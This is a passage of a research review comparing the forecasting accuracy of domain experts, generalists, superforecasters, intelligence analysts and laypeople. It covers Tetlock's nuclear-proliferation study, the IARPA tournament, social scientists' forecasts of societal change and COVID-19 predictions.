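Averaged over the three periods, proliferation specialists scored 0.034 and generalists 0.057. At five years, the specialists only tied with answering "no" to every question, because almost none of the events happened. At 10 and 25 years, both groups beat both baselines, the specialists by wide margins and the generalists more narrowly. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and generalists 0.092, a difference that chance could easily produce. Both groups beat the base-rate baseline, so their border forecasts contained real information, but the specialists' forecasts contained no more of it than the generalists'.

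Nearly all of the proliferation specialists' advantage came from discrimination. Calibration under Murphy's formula was nearly the same for both groups, at 0.002 for specialists and 0.003 for generalists. Resolution, the part of the formula that reflects discrimination, was 0.046 for specialists and 0.023 for generalists. The 25-year forecasts for individual countries, averaged over both years, show where this advantage came from.

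| Country | Declared by 2022? | Specialists | Generalists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | Yes | 75% | 54% |
| North Korea | Yes | 72% | 52% |
| Pakistan | Yes | 71% | 51% |
| Iran | No | 52% | 46% |
| Iraq | No | 37% | 49% |
| Saudi Arabia | No | 6% | 14% |
| Germany | No | 6% | 5% |
| Japan | No | 5% | 10% |
| Taiwan | No | 1% | 7% |
| Average of 12 others | No | 4% | 8% |

The generalists identified the right five candidates for nuclear proliferation but gave each a probability near 50%. The specialists distinguished India, North Korea and Pakistan from Iran and Iraq. Generalists also seem to have used 50% to mean "I don't know". The published error counts imply that they answered exactly 50% in 49 of their 160 forecasts about events that happened, compared with 6 of 75 for the specialists.

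Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the danger, since people who study a threat have a career interest in it. On average, specialists overestimated proliferation by about 1 percentage point and generalists by 3. That gap is small and the margins of error overlap, so false alarms are better evidence of a difference. Among forecasts that put the probability above 50%, specialists were wrong in 15 of 66 (23%) and generalists in 37 of 83 (45%). Both groups slightly underestimated how much borders would change.

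### How accuracy fell with time

Brier scores got worse on both subjects as the forecast period lengthened, about two and a half times as fast on borders as on proliferation. Part of this decline is unrelated to skill, because more happens in 25 years than in five, and as long as events remain rare, a higher base rate makes them harder to predict by any method, including the baselines. Border forecasters had about a third less error than the base-rate baseline at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth less at 25. Proliferation specialists had about two-thirds less at 10 years and half less at 25.

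Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), replying to commentators in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, used a measure of accuracy that does not depend on the base rate. It is the chance that a randomly chosen event was given a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-event, so 0.5 is pure guessing and 1 is perfect. As the forecast range grew from 5 to 25 years, accuracy on proliferation fell from 0.98 to 0.97 for specialists and from 0.93 to 0.89 for generalists. On borders, it fell from 0.86 to 0.75. Both groups' 25-year proliferation forecasts were therefore more accurate than the 5-year border forecasts, so the subject mattered more than how far ahead the forecasts looked. Even the 25-year border forecasts were well above chance.

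The five-year figures are much weaker evidence than they look, because only one event on the nuclear list, Pakistan's tests in 1998, happened within five years of a forecast. In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues write that a government that acted whenever the specialists' five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of proliferation events, with a false-positive rate of 4%. The 82% appears to be the share of specialists in 1997, nine of 11, who gave Pakistan at least a 30% chance.

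Long-range forecasting is difficult partly because of the arithmetic. If a country has a constant 10% chance of going nuclear in each five-year period, its chance is $1-0.9^2 = 19\%$ over 10 years and $1-0.9^5 = 41\%$ over 25 years. Most participants who started at 10% or higher raised their longer-range forecasts by less than this formula implies. Proliferation specialists came closest to the formula, and Tetlock and colleagues count this as a further sign of skill. But in their regression, expertise did not significantly predict how closely people followed the formula ($p = 0.31$), so this is weak evidence of specialists' skill.

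They also fitted curves to the scores and extended them to 100 years. On these curves, border forecasters' accuracy falls to that of always saying 50% just after year 50, while proliferation forecasters' accuracy is still higher at year 100. But three time horizons are little evidence for a 100-year projection, and always saying 50% is an easy benchmark to beat.

### Counting near misses as events

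Iran did not declare a nuclear weapon by 2022, but it could have, and a forecaster who gave it a 52% chance of doing so may have judged the risk correctly. Tetlock and colleagues therefore rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. They first considered with other colleagues which alternative outcomes since 1997 were at least moderately plausible, and only an Iranian bomb qualified.

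It is easy to work out who gains from such a change. Turning a "no" into a "yes" changes the score of a forecast $f$ by

$$(1-f)^2 - f^2 = 1 - 2f$$

so it helps whichever group gave the higher probability. With averages of 52% and 46% on Iran over 25 years, the specialists' score on that question would improve by 0.04 and the generalists' would worsen by 0.08. Over the whole set of questions, the specialists' lead grows slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

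A wider arms race would reduce the specialists' lead over generalists. Specialists would have lost 0.24 more than generalists on the Iraq question if Iraq had also gone nuclear, and 0.16 more on the Saudi Arabia question if Saudi Arabia had. When Tetlock and colleagues assumed that Iraq, Saudi Arabia and Libya had gone nuclear as well as Iran, the lead shrank to 0.36 standard deviations. In their reply to commentators, they warn that the lead "would vanish fast" if an Iranian bomb set off a chain reaction in the Arab world and beyond. But by their own calculation, the lead would vanish only if proliferation spread well beyond these four countries.

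The ranking reverses for nuclear war, which the 1997 group also forecast. Specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat at 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while generalists said 13% and 18%. No such war happened, so the specialists scored better, 0.01 against 0.06. Had one broken out between 1997 and 2007, they would have scored 0.85 and the generalists 0.73. Under this scoring rule, any group that gives a danger lower odds than the others will score better if it never materializes, so a good score in that case is weak evidence that the danger was small.

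Tetlock and colleagues rescored the border questions as if Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had seceded, changing one outcome at a time. Specialists and generalists were still about equally accurate.

### Why expertise might help on only one of the subjects

The proliferation specialists forecast well even though they had to rush, so rushing probably doesn't explain why the border specialists did poorly.

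Tetlock and colleagues prefer to explain the difference by how much is known in each field. Building a nuclear bomb requires certain materials, engineering and money, and a government that wants one despite sanctions and threats. Someone who knows these conditions can check them country by country. Borders change in many ways, so knowing about Spain's separatists is little help in forecasting what Ethiopia's will do. Treisman, one of the commentators, describes the difference as one of "causal regularity". He thinks expertise helps most on subjects of medium regularity, because non-experts can also predict the very regular ones and even experts can't predict the very irregular ones.

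It is plausible that proliferation is easier to forecast than border changes because it is more regular, but the study cannot really test this. The main evidence that proliferation is more regular is that people forecast it better, which is what regularity is meant to explain. The study also covers only two subjects, which differ in many other ways. A fair test would rate a range of subjects for regularity before scoring the forecasts. The reply to commentators suggests another test, a new tournament from 2024 to 2049 in which some generalists get a checklist of the conditions for building a bomb. If regularity is the reason, the checklist should make those generalists nearly as accurate as the specialists on proliferation, and a similar checklist for borders should help much less.

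Two more specific explanations can be roughly checked against the published numbers, and neither fits them well. Poast argues in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that proliferation is a technical subject and that non-specialists overestimate how easy it is to build a weapon. That is consistent with their false alarms, but it should have made their forecasts too high for every country. For the three countries that did go nuclear, their forecasts were about 20 points lower than the specialists'. India's technical ability was not in doubt, since it had tested a device 14 years before the first forecasts.

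Solingen, another commentator, suggests that generalists were thinking like "neorealists", scholars who expect states to arm themselves because they can't trust anyone else to protect them. This would have led generalists to overrate countries with the means to build a bomb and a hostile nuclear neighbour, such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Tetlock and colleagues see support for this in the fact that generalists gave most such countries higher probabilities than specialists did. However, the generalists' probabilities were also about twice the specialists' for the 12 other candidates, to which the theory does not specially apply. Specialists and generalists also gave nearly the same average answer, 5.8 and 5.6 on a nine-point scale, when asked in the 1997 questionnaire whether power politics would continue to dominate the world.

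A rationale that one forecaster gave in 1997 is the best clue to what the specialists knew. The forecaster wrote that many states could build a bomb but strong forces deterred most of them. The exceptions were South Asia, where nationalism would outweigh sanctions, and North Korea, which was 5 to 10 years from a bomb. The Middle East was uncertain because Israel and the United States were watching it. Every part of this held up, and most of it is political judgment about particular regions. Judging by the pattern of forecasts, Tetlock and colleagues think most specialists reasoned this way and most generalists did not.

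### Small numbers and easy questions

There were only four specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and the small number of events limits the evidence even more. The proliferation result depends on three countries. Its significance test ($p < 0.001$) treats 126 pairs of averages, one pair for each question and period, as independent. Pakistan alone supplies six of the pairs, so the true uncertainty is much larger than the test implies. The result is also one success in two attempts, after a main study in which specialists and generalists had tied. In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues accept that the result could be a fluke, since specialists will win some comparisons by luck if researchers make enough of them.

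Participants could also answer only in steps of 0.1, and were told to round down to zero if a risk seemed closer to zero than to 10%. A forecaster who put a risk at 4% therefore gave the same answer as one who saw no risk, and 65% of all answers were zero. This rounding barely affects Brier scores, but it hides how well people judged small risks. Most participants finished the nuclear questions in about an hour, or roughly a minute per forecast.

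The researchers also chose the candidate countries. They left out countries like Iceland, but still included Sweden, Brazil and Argentina, which anyone following the news could rule out. A sceptic could argue that these easy cases explain the good scores. Tetlock and colleagues partly agree, attributing the predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

Easy cases explain much of how well both groups did against chance, but not the gap between them. Tetlock and colleagues report that the specialists kept their lead when only the three actual proliferators counted as hard cases, when Iran was added, and when other states that monitoring agencies were watching in 1997 were added too. The first test is too generous, because someone who said 100% for every country would get a perfect score. The country averages and the published spread of answers imply a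 25-year Brier score on India, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran and Iraq of about 0.19 for specialists and 0.28 for generalists. So on the five cases that were in doubt, the specialists did somewhat better than always saying 50%, and the generalists did slightly worse.

### Few other long-range forecasts can be scored

This study gets attention despite its limits because there is so little other evidence. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked on behalf of Open Philanthropy for the track record of forecasts made at least 10 years ahead. He found a few evaluations of large collections of forecasts and judged that all of them had serious flaws. He then commissioned a new evaluation, but could not learn much from it either.

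Many long-range forecasts are too vague to score, such as one from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Precise forecasts rarely come with a probability, so nobody can tell whether a wrong one was made confidently or hesitantly. There is usually no baseline to show how hard the question was. Muehlhauser found that the people who ran or funded even the best-known forecasting exercises apparently never checked their accuracy, which gave forecasters little reason to try hard. He knew of no study that scored a large and varied set of long-range forecasts while avoiding these problems. Tetlock's project came closest. Its 25-year results appeared in 2023, and a note in Muehlhauser's review points readers to them. The study's acknowledgements credit Muehlhauser with prodding its authors into writing it up.

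Before that, people on both sides mostly argued from anecdotes or shorter-range forecasts. Tetlock and Gardner wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". The proliferation result is a modest counterexample, since what the specialists predicted about Pakistan and North Korea was not obvious to other professionals. The review for Open Philanthropy also cites unpublished data from the Good Judgment Project, where most forecasts looked one to six months ahead. About a year before a question closed, ordinary volunteers were roughly at chance in judging which outcome was more likely. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and were about as accurate as they were four months before closing. That suggests the best forecasters' accuracy declines slowly, but these forecasts looked only about a year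 ahead, not 25 years.

Tarsney says in *Can we predictably improve the far future?* that accurate, non-trivial predictions more than a century ahead are very hard to find. The 1997 group forecast the chance of nuclear war up to a century ahead. Specialists put it at 29% by 2047 and 40% by 2097. Generalists had been more worried than specialists about the first 25 years, but they gave almost the same figures for these later dates, 30% and 42%.

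## Intelligence analysts and conflict experts against amateurs

Experts forecast far better than undergraduates in Tetlock's main study, but the two groups were nearly level, and both close to chance, in an experiment on real conflicts. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *The Ombudsman*, collected 106 forecasts by experts and 169 by novices of what the parties in eight conflicts would decide. Armstrong had also proposed the seersucker theory. According to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a summary from the journal's publisher, experts picked the right decision 32% of the time and undergraduates 29%. Random choice would have been right 28% of the time, which implies an average of three or four options per forecast.

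This experiment is about as direct a test against chance as anyone has run, but it is small. With 106 forecasts, the experts' hit rate of 32% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 41%. The gap between experts and novices has a margin of about 11 points. Both margins are too narrow because they are calculated as if the forecasts were independent, when all of them concerned the same eight conflicts. The results are consistent with experts being useless at this task or having a modest advantage that the experiment was too small to detect.

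The conflicts included a border dispute between Iraq and Syria in the 1970s and an unfolding dispute between football players and management. Green and Armstrong disguised the Iraqi case, presumably so that nobody could remember the answer. The disguise also left specialists on Iraq with only their general knowledge of how conflicts go. In Tetlock's long-range study, the proliferation specialists' lead seems to have come mostly from judgments about particular regions, and forecasters can't use that kind of knowledge on a disguised case. So I read the result narrowly, as evidence that general expertise in conflict adds little when someone has only a short description to work from.

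Green and Armstrong's participants picked one decision for each conflict and gave no probabilities, so an expert who thought two outcomes about equally likely still had to choose one. The hit rates cannot show whether the experts knew when they were guessing. That may be why the gap between experts and undergraduates was so much smaller than in Tetlock's study, where the experts' advantage seems to have come partly from avoiding confident mistakes.

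### The IARPA tournament

The US intelligence agencies ran a much larger test, in which people gave probabilities and could revise them as news came in. After a National Academy of Sciences report urged the agencies to track the accuracy of their analysts' forecasts, IARPA paid five research groups to compete at forecasting world events. Each group recruited its own forecasters and devised its own way of combining their answers. Tetlock and Mellers' Good Judgment Project won. According to AI Impacts, it beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and beat rival university teams by 30% to 70%.

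*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analyses more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events in the project's first two years. The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs, and required them to have a bachelor's degree and take about two hours of psychological and political tests. The volunteers were amateurs in that forecasting politics was not their job, but they knew more about politics than most people.

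The project also ran experiments on its volunteers. In the first year it randomly assigned them to training in probability, training in imagining scenarios, or no training. It also assigned them to work alone, alone while seeing what others believed, or in teams of about 15. The probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for wishful thinking.

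### Where the 30% claim came from

IARPA had meanwhile helped set up a prediction market for professional analysts on the government's classified network. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at $0.60, the price implies a probability of about 60%. The analysts traded points instead of money. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people between 2010 and 2020, when funding ran out.

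On November 1, 2013, David Ignatius wrote in his Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed* that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts "who could read intercepts and other secret data". He cited an unnamed participant in the project. The claim spread widely, and people often restated it as superforecasters beating the CIA.

The study usually cited for this is an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA official in charge of the tournament, and three colleagues. They compared the project's forecasts with the analysts' market on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's best method scored 0.15 and the market scored 0.23, a 34.7% difference in error based on the unrounded scores. The tournament used Brier's original 0-to-2 scale, on which always saying 50% scores 0.5, so both groups did far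 better than chance.

Goldstein's study supports a number similar to the one in Ignatius's newspaper column, but it was not the column's source. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, point out that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when the column appeared. They suggest that Ignatius may have seen results from the previous year, but say they do not know.

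It also did not test superforecasters on their own, because the winning method drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters. The project's own researchers helped spread the confusion. In a 2017 paper, Mellers and colleagues cited Goldstein for the claim that superforecasters had outperformed analysts by roughly 30%.

### How the forecasts were combined

The winning method, called "All Surveys Logit", combined recent forecasts from selected volunteers, giving more weight to people with good past accuracy, relevant expertise and promising test results. It then "extremized" the result, pushing it closer to 0% or 100%. The reasoning is that each person holds only part of the evidence, so the average of their views is usually too cautious.

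A common formula for extremizing turns a probability $p$ into

$$\frac{p^a}{p^a+(1-p)^a}$$

With $a = 1.5$, a crowd forecast of 80% becomes 89%. If the events that a crowd rates at 80% happened 90% of the time, the unadjusted forecasts would score 0.10 on average on the 0-to-1 scale, and the extremized ones 0.09. Extremizing would reduce the error by a tenth without the crowd learning anything new.

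The analysts' market price had no such correction. A like-for-like comparison has to use the project's own prediction market, in which volunteers traded much as the analysts did. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the research consultancy Arb, puts the volunteers' advantage in that comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant.

| Volunteers' forecasts | Analysts' forecasts | Result |
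| --- | --- | --- |
| Best weighted and extremized method | Prediction market | Volunteers 34.7% more accurate |
| Prediction market | Prediction market | Volunteers about 10% more accurate, not significant |
| Simple average | Prediction market | Volunteers notably less accurate |
| Individual superforecasters | Individual analysts | No data |

Most of the 34.7% therefore probably came from how the project combined its forecasts. Tetlock's account, which AI Impacts quotes, supports this. He said the project beat the analysts' market by 25% or 30%, about the same margin by which superforecasters were beating the project's public market. If superforecasters had a similar lead over both markets, the analysts and the ordinary volunteers must have been roughly equally accurate.

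Goldstein's team chose All Surveys Logit after seeing the results of about 20 methods, which could overstate its accuracy, though they replied that several others came within 2% of it. They also suggested that paying the volunteers might have improved their forecasts. Nobody knows how much the same method would have improved the analysts' forecasts. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, cite later work suggesting that the skill of the people in a crowd may matter more than the method of combining their answers, so some of the gap might have remained even if both groups' forecasts had been combined the same way.

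Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler state that Good Judgment has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. Their closest evidence is indirect and comes from the tournament's fourth year, when the superforecasters' own prediction market did not differ significantly in accuracy from All Surveys Logit, which had beaten the analysts the year before. It's reasonable to infer that a superforecaster market would have beaten the analysts' market too, but that would compare people selected for accuracy with analysts who were not.

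### Were the analysts forecasting their own subjects?

Intelligence analysts usually specialize, and the tournament's questions covered the whole world. Christian Ruhl, commenting on Leech and Yagudin's earlier review of this evidence, asks whether the market measured expert opinion. An analyst of politics in the Horn of Africa, for example, might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. People chose which questions to answer, so they may have kept to subjects they knew, or treated the market as a game or a break from work.

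This objection weakens both the 34.7% and 10% figures as evidence about domain expertise. If many analysts answered questions outside their speciality, the market comparison was between two groups of generalists, one with security clearances. It would then be a better test of secret information than of subject knowledge, and the results would suggest that secret information added little.

That may be partly because the questions had to be ones that ordinary volunteers could answer and whose outcomes would become public. Secret information probably helps more when a government is hiding a decision. IFP gives Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as an example. US intelligence was calling the risk notable in early December 2021 and later very high, while Metaculus users did not put it above 50% until mid-February. One case proves little, but intercepts could plausibly explain the earlier warning.

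The market was also a poor proxy for the written reports that intelligence agencies normally produce. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the two. Reports tend to use phrases such as "it is likely that", so the researchers had analysts read them and translate them into probabilities. The market's forecasts were more accurate than these probabilities. Reading the reports did not, on average, make the analysts' own forecasts more accurate.

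The result depends heavily on the translation. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, found a correlation of 0.98 between the accuracy of readers' own forecasts and how accurate the reports looked in their translations. The average scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 depending on the reader. With only five readers, the correlation is uncertain, but it suggests that the readers' own views may have influenced their translations. Stastny and Lehner published a reply. On this evidence, it is hard to say how accurate the reports were.

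### What the most accurate volunteers had in common

The volunteers' results give a more direct measure of what knowledge adds, because people with different amounts of it answered questions from the same list under the same rules. To make the scores comparable, the researchers took a person's average daily Brier score on each question and standardized it:

$$\frac{\text{person's score} - \text{group's average score}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's scores}}$$

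They then averaged the result over all the questions the person had answered. Someone who chose hard questions was thus not penalized for it.

Mellers and colleagues found that the same people tended to stay accurate over time, which would not happen if success were mostly luck. Political knowledge, cognitive ability and open-mindedness were among the traits that predicted accuracy. As an example of how knowledge could help, they cite a 2011 question on whether the UN General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by the end of September. Someone who had only read that most members were in favour might expect a quick "yes", but someone who knew the institution would know how easily a vote can be delayed.

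Other predictors of accuracy had less to do with prior knowledge. Forecasters were more accurate if they spent longer on a question, revised their forecasts more often, had training in probability or worked in teams. The evidence is strongest for training and teams, because Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to them. Teams shared articles and argued about the evidence, and AI Impacts reports that they were 23% more accurate than individuals on average. The link between political knowledge and accuracy is only a correlation, and people who know a lot about politics may also care more and work harder.

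The tournament scored forecasts every day, so people who updated often could score better without having made better initial forecasts. Suppose two people give an event a 60% chance, and news halfway through makes it nearly certain. On the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better, the person who never updates scores 0.16, while the one who moves to 98% on hearing the news scores about 0.08. The tournament therefore partly rewarded keeping up with the news. That is valuable in an adviser who reports every week, but much less so in someone who makes a single forecast about the next decade.

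Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed over 40 possible signs of forecasting skill from more than 20 papers and sorted them into five groups, in rough order of how strongly they relate to accuracy:

1. Accuracy on earlier questions.
2. Agreement with other forecasters.
3. Behaviour, such as how often people update.
4. Psychological traits, such as fluid intelligence and open-mindedness.
5. Expertise.

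Expertise came last, but the category combines tests of political knowledge with degrees, publication records, media appearances and self-rated expertise. Mellers and colleagues' positive result came from a test of what people knew. The strongest negative finding, from a passage by Atanasov and Himmelstein that Yagudin quotes, is that asking forecasters about their expertise or thinking patterns does not help to identify who will be consistently accurate. Tetlock and many later researchers have classified experts largely by asking them, so some of their comparisons may have understated how much knowledge helps.

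Agreement with others ranks high because the crowd is usually more accurate than most of its members. A typical measure is the squared gap between a person's forecast and the crowd's. It is useful for distant events because nobody has to wait for the outcome. But it assumes that the crowd is not biased in one direction, and if the crowd is biased, it penalizes the people who see the mistake.

We cannot tell from the volunteers' scores how much basic knowledge matters, because everyone had at least a degree and an interest in world events. Among them, more knowledge helped somewhat, and so did effort and practice with probabilities. This broadly agrees with Tetlock's view that extra knowledge soon brings diminishing returns, but it does not support his stronger claim that extra knowledge adds almost nothing.

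### Professional forecasts that did well

David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored more than 1,500 forecasts that analysts at an intelligence agency, presumably Canadian, made between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts were right about three-quarters of the time and were well calibrated, according to *Forecasting can be useful, but only if done well* (2014), a blog post reproducing an article from The Economist.

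Good calibration is weak evidence that the analysts took on hard questions, because someone who says 99% about near-certainties will also be well calibrated. The Economist nonetheless treats it as an answer to cynics who suspect them of sticking to easy cases. The hit rate is better evidence, since analysts who forecast only obvious things should have been right more than three-quarters of the time. But no amateurs answered the same questions, and if about three-quarters of the possible events never happened, always saying "no" would have had a similar hit rate. The study shows that professionals can attach sensible probabilities to their judgments, but not that their expertise was the reason.

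The Canadian analysts' errors also tended toward underconfidence, especially on matters of greater importance to policy, whereas those of Tetlock's experts tended toward overconfidence. Mandel suggests this may be because analysts are accountable for what they write. An analyst who gives a minister a confident wrong answer may have to explain it, while Tetlock's participants were anonymous and had little to lose from a bold forecast. The Canadian forecasts were also part of the analysts' ordinary work, so the analysts probably took more care over each one and stayed closer to their own subjects.

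Underconfidence is a fairly small error. If events rated at 75% happen 90% of the time, the calibration penalty is $0.15^2$, or about 0.02, compared with 0.04 for someone who says 90% and is right 70% of the time. An agency that keeps records can also correct underconfidence with the same kind of adjustment the Good Judgment Project used on its crowds. Most intelligence organizations do not track their accuracy, so they cannot tell which way to adjust.

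### Leech and Yagudin's review

By 2022, many people interested in forecasting considered it settled that skilled generalists beat experts. Leech and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, looked for the studies behind this belief and found surprisingly few. They were 99% confident that skilled forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that skilled forecasters beat simple models, but they did not reach a similar conclusion about whether skilled forecasters beat experts.

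Several studies in the review had serious flaws. Some experts had goals besides accuracy, and some groups of experts were too small to produce a good combined forecast. In the study rated best, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one analysis, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%. The review excluded Tetlock's 2005 book because it had no group of known skilled amateurs. Leech later noted that he and others had wrongly remembered the book's "dilettantes" as skilled amateurs.

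Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected that most of the research in the review did not include superforecasters, so it provided little evidence about them. That is true, but for the same reason the research could not support the popular claim. He added that combining superforecasters and experts gives the best results, which the review does not dispute.

In their 2023 article, Leech and Yagudin were somewhat more favourable to forecasters. They saw good reason to suspect that the best forecasters have an advantage of 10% or more over experts without training in probability. The tournament only weakly supports that figure, because its 10% gap was not statistically significant and involved volunteers in general, not just the best forecasters. They also stressed that hardly anyone has compared the best forecasters with the best experts. A client can identify a good forecaster from a public record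 but usually has to choose an expert by reputation, so the practical choice may be between an excellent forecaster and an average expert. Given the same difficulty in identifying good experts, Ruhl instead sees forecasting platforms mainly as a way to find the ones worth listening to.

In their 2022 review, Leech and Yagudin also suggested that becoming a top forecaster may not be very hard, giving a 33% chance that expertise, basic training and regular practice are enough to match the best. One reason was a tournament in which Yagudin's team had a relative Brier score four times better than that of a team of supposed top forecasters. Leech and Yagudin gave a 40% chance that expertise helps more in complex fields such as machine learning, where a forecaster may need to understand the technology before judging what it will do next. They proposed recruiting machine-learning researchers who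 enjoy forecasting and keeping those who prove accurate.

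## Social scientists, political scientists and health professionals since 2020

Most of the studies so far tested forecasts of whether an event would happen, but in spring 2020 a large group of researchers asked social scientists to forecast numbers, such as how polarized Americans would be in each month of the following year. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, found that these forecasts were on average no more accurate than those of laypeople or of simple spreadsheet formulas.

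The group ran two tournaments in which each team chose which of 12 monthly statistics about the United States to forecast. The statistics covered life satisfaction and positive and negative emotion, all estimated from Twitter posts, as well as support for each main party, political polarization, and bias concerning African Americans, Asian Americans and women's careers. In the first tournament, 86 teams received 39 months of past data and forecast May 2020 to April 2021. In the second, 120 teams received six more months of data and forecast November 2020 to April 2021.

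### Scoring a forecast of a number

The Brier score needs probabilities, but these teams gave single figures, on very different scales. The researchers therefore used the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a team's average miss by the average month-to-month change in the past data:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{average of } |\text{forecast} - \text{actual}|}{\text{average of } |\text{this month} - \text{last month}| \text{ in the past data}}$$

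If support for a party moved by an average of 1 percentage point a month in the past data and a team missed by an average of 3 points, its MASE would be 3. Lower scores are better. A score of 1 means the team's average miss was as large as that of someone who predicted, for each month in the past data, no change from the month before.

The teams' average scores ranged from about 1 to 6 across the 12 statistics in the first tournament and from 0.8 to 4.2 in the second. They were worse than 1 on nine statistics in the first and eight in the second. A score of 1 is hard to beat when forecasting up to a year ahead, because the denominator measures changes over a single month. If a series drifts at random, its typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of time. Someone who forecast no change would then score about 2.4 over 12 months (the average of $\sqrt{1}$ to $\sqrt{12}$)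 and about 1.8 over six. If a series only fluctuates around a fixed average, forecasting that average would score about 0.7. So a score of 2 could be good on one statistic and poor on another.

### Laypeople and three simple rules

Comparing the scientists with other forecasts of the same months is more informative. For the first tournament, 802 US laypeople made forecasts from the same data. The scientists were significantly more accurate on life satisfaction, polarization and the two measures of bias about women's careers, but not on the other eight statistics. Their average error was smaller than the laypeople's on 11 of the 12, usually by an amount that could easily be due to chance. The scientists may well have been slightly more accurate overall, but the comparison slightly favored them because they could work in teams, while the laypeople answered alone.

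The three rules were the historical average, a random walk (the latest value plus random steps like those seen in the past) and a straight line fitted to a randomly chosen stretch of past data.

| Number of statistics, out of 12, on which scientists were significantly more accurate than | First tournament | Second tournament |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laypeople | 4 | Not tested |
| The average of the three rules | 3 | 7 |
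| Each of the three rules | 1 | 5 |

The last row is a demanding test, because nobody knew beforehand which rule would do best. In the second tournament, the rules' errors were on average about 43% larger than the scientists'. The Forecasting Collaborative call this difference small, but it means the scientists had about 30% less error, which would be a useful improvement. However, a straight-line forecast had only half the scientists' error on polarization, and it beat even the five best teams for each statistic about half the time.

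Timing explains some of the errors. The teams mostly started their forecasts near the last values they had seen, from early 2020. Many of the statistics then shifted unusually in the first months of the pandemic and later moved back towards normal. As a result, the average error was 3.16 for the first six months and 2.59 for the following six, although forecasts normally get worse further into the future. Among teams that entered both tournaments, six more months of data reduced the error for the same months from 2.54 to 1.99. But their revised forecasts were no more accurate than those of teams that had just joined, so following the first tournament and seeing their own mistakes gave them no measurable advantage.

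### Which social scientists did better

About 40% of the forecasts in each tournament came from intuition or theory alone. In the first tournament, these were not significantly better than the laypeople's, whereas forecasts that used past data were. A psychologist's general knowledge of prejudice, for example, seems to have been little use for this task without data on past trends. Simpler statistical models also did better than complex ones.

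Teams with subject expertise, measured by whether a member had published on the topic, made smaller errors. So did teams with a member who had entered forecasting tournaments before. Confidence in one's expertise or in the forecast was unrelated to accuracy. This fits the evidence from the IARPA tournament that asking people about their own expertise does not identify the accurate forecasters.

However, publications explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy, and tournament experience explained about 1%. Accuracy depended far more on which statistic was being forecast than on who forecast it. These are also only correlations, and the teams picked their own topics, so the published specialists may have taken more care over subjects they liked.

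UCLA Anderson Review's *Experts Struggle to Accurately Forecast Societal Change* describes another study from the start of the pandemic, in which laypeople expected psychologists and public health scientists to predict the pandemic's social effects most accurately. The social scientists' predictions were not much better than laypeople's.

### Experts and laypeople on COVID-19

Experts had a much clearer lead over the public in forecasting the disease itself. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 UK experts and 2,086 UK laypeople four questions (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). The experts were the kinds of people the media were asking for predictions. Most were statisticians, mathematical modellers or clinicians, and only 19 were epidemiologists.

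Participants gave a best guess and then a range, or prediction interval, that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. If people judge their uncertainty accurately, about 25% of outcomes should fall outside their ranges. If many more do, the ranges are too narrow, which is a sign of overconfidence. In the table, "numerate" laypeople are the quarter who scored highest on a numeracy test.

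| Question (to the end of 2020) | Outcome | Median guess: experts | Median guess: numerate laypeople | Outside range: experts | Outside range: numerate laypeople | Outside range: all laypeople |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 64% | 84% | 90% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 60% | 88% | 92% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, worldwide | 4.6 | 10 | 30 | 58% | 90% | 90% |
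| Deaths per 1,000 infected, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 43% | 73% | 80% |

The experts were more accurate than laypeople but badly overconfident. A well-calibrated forecaster's ranges would have contained three of the four outcomes on average. The experts' ranges contained 1.8, those of numerate laypeople 0.7, and those of all laypeople 0.5.

Anyone can pass this test by giving very wide ranges, so Recchia and colleagues also combined each group's ranges into a single forecast and used a score that penalizes width as well as misses. The experts scored better than the numerate laypeople on all four questions.

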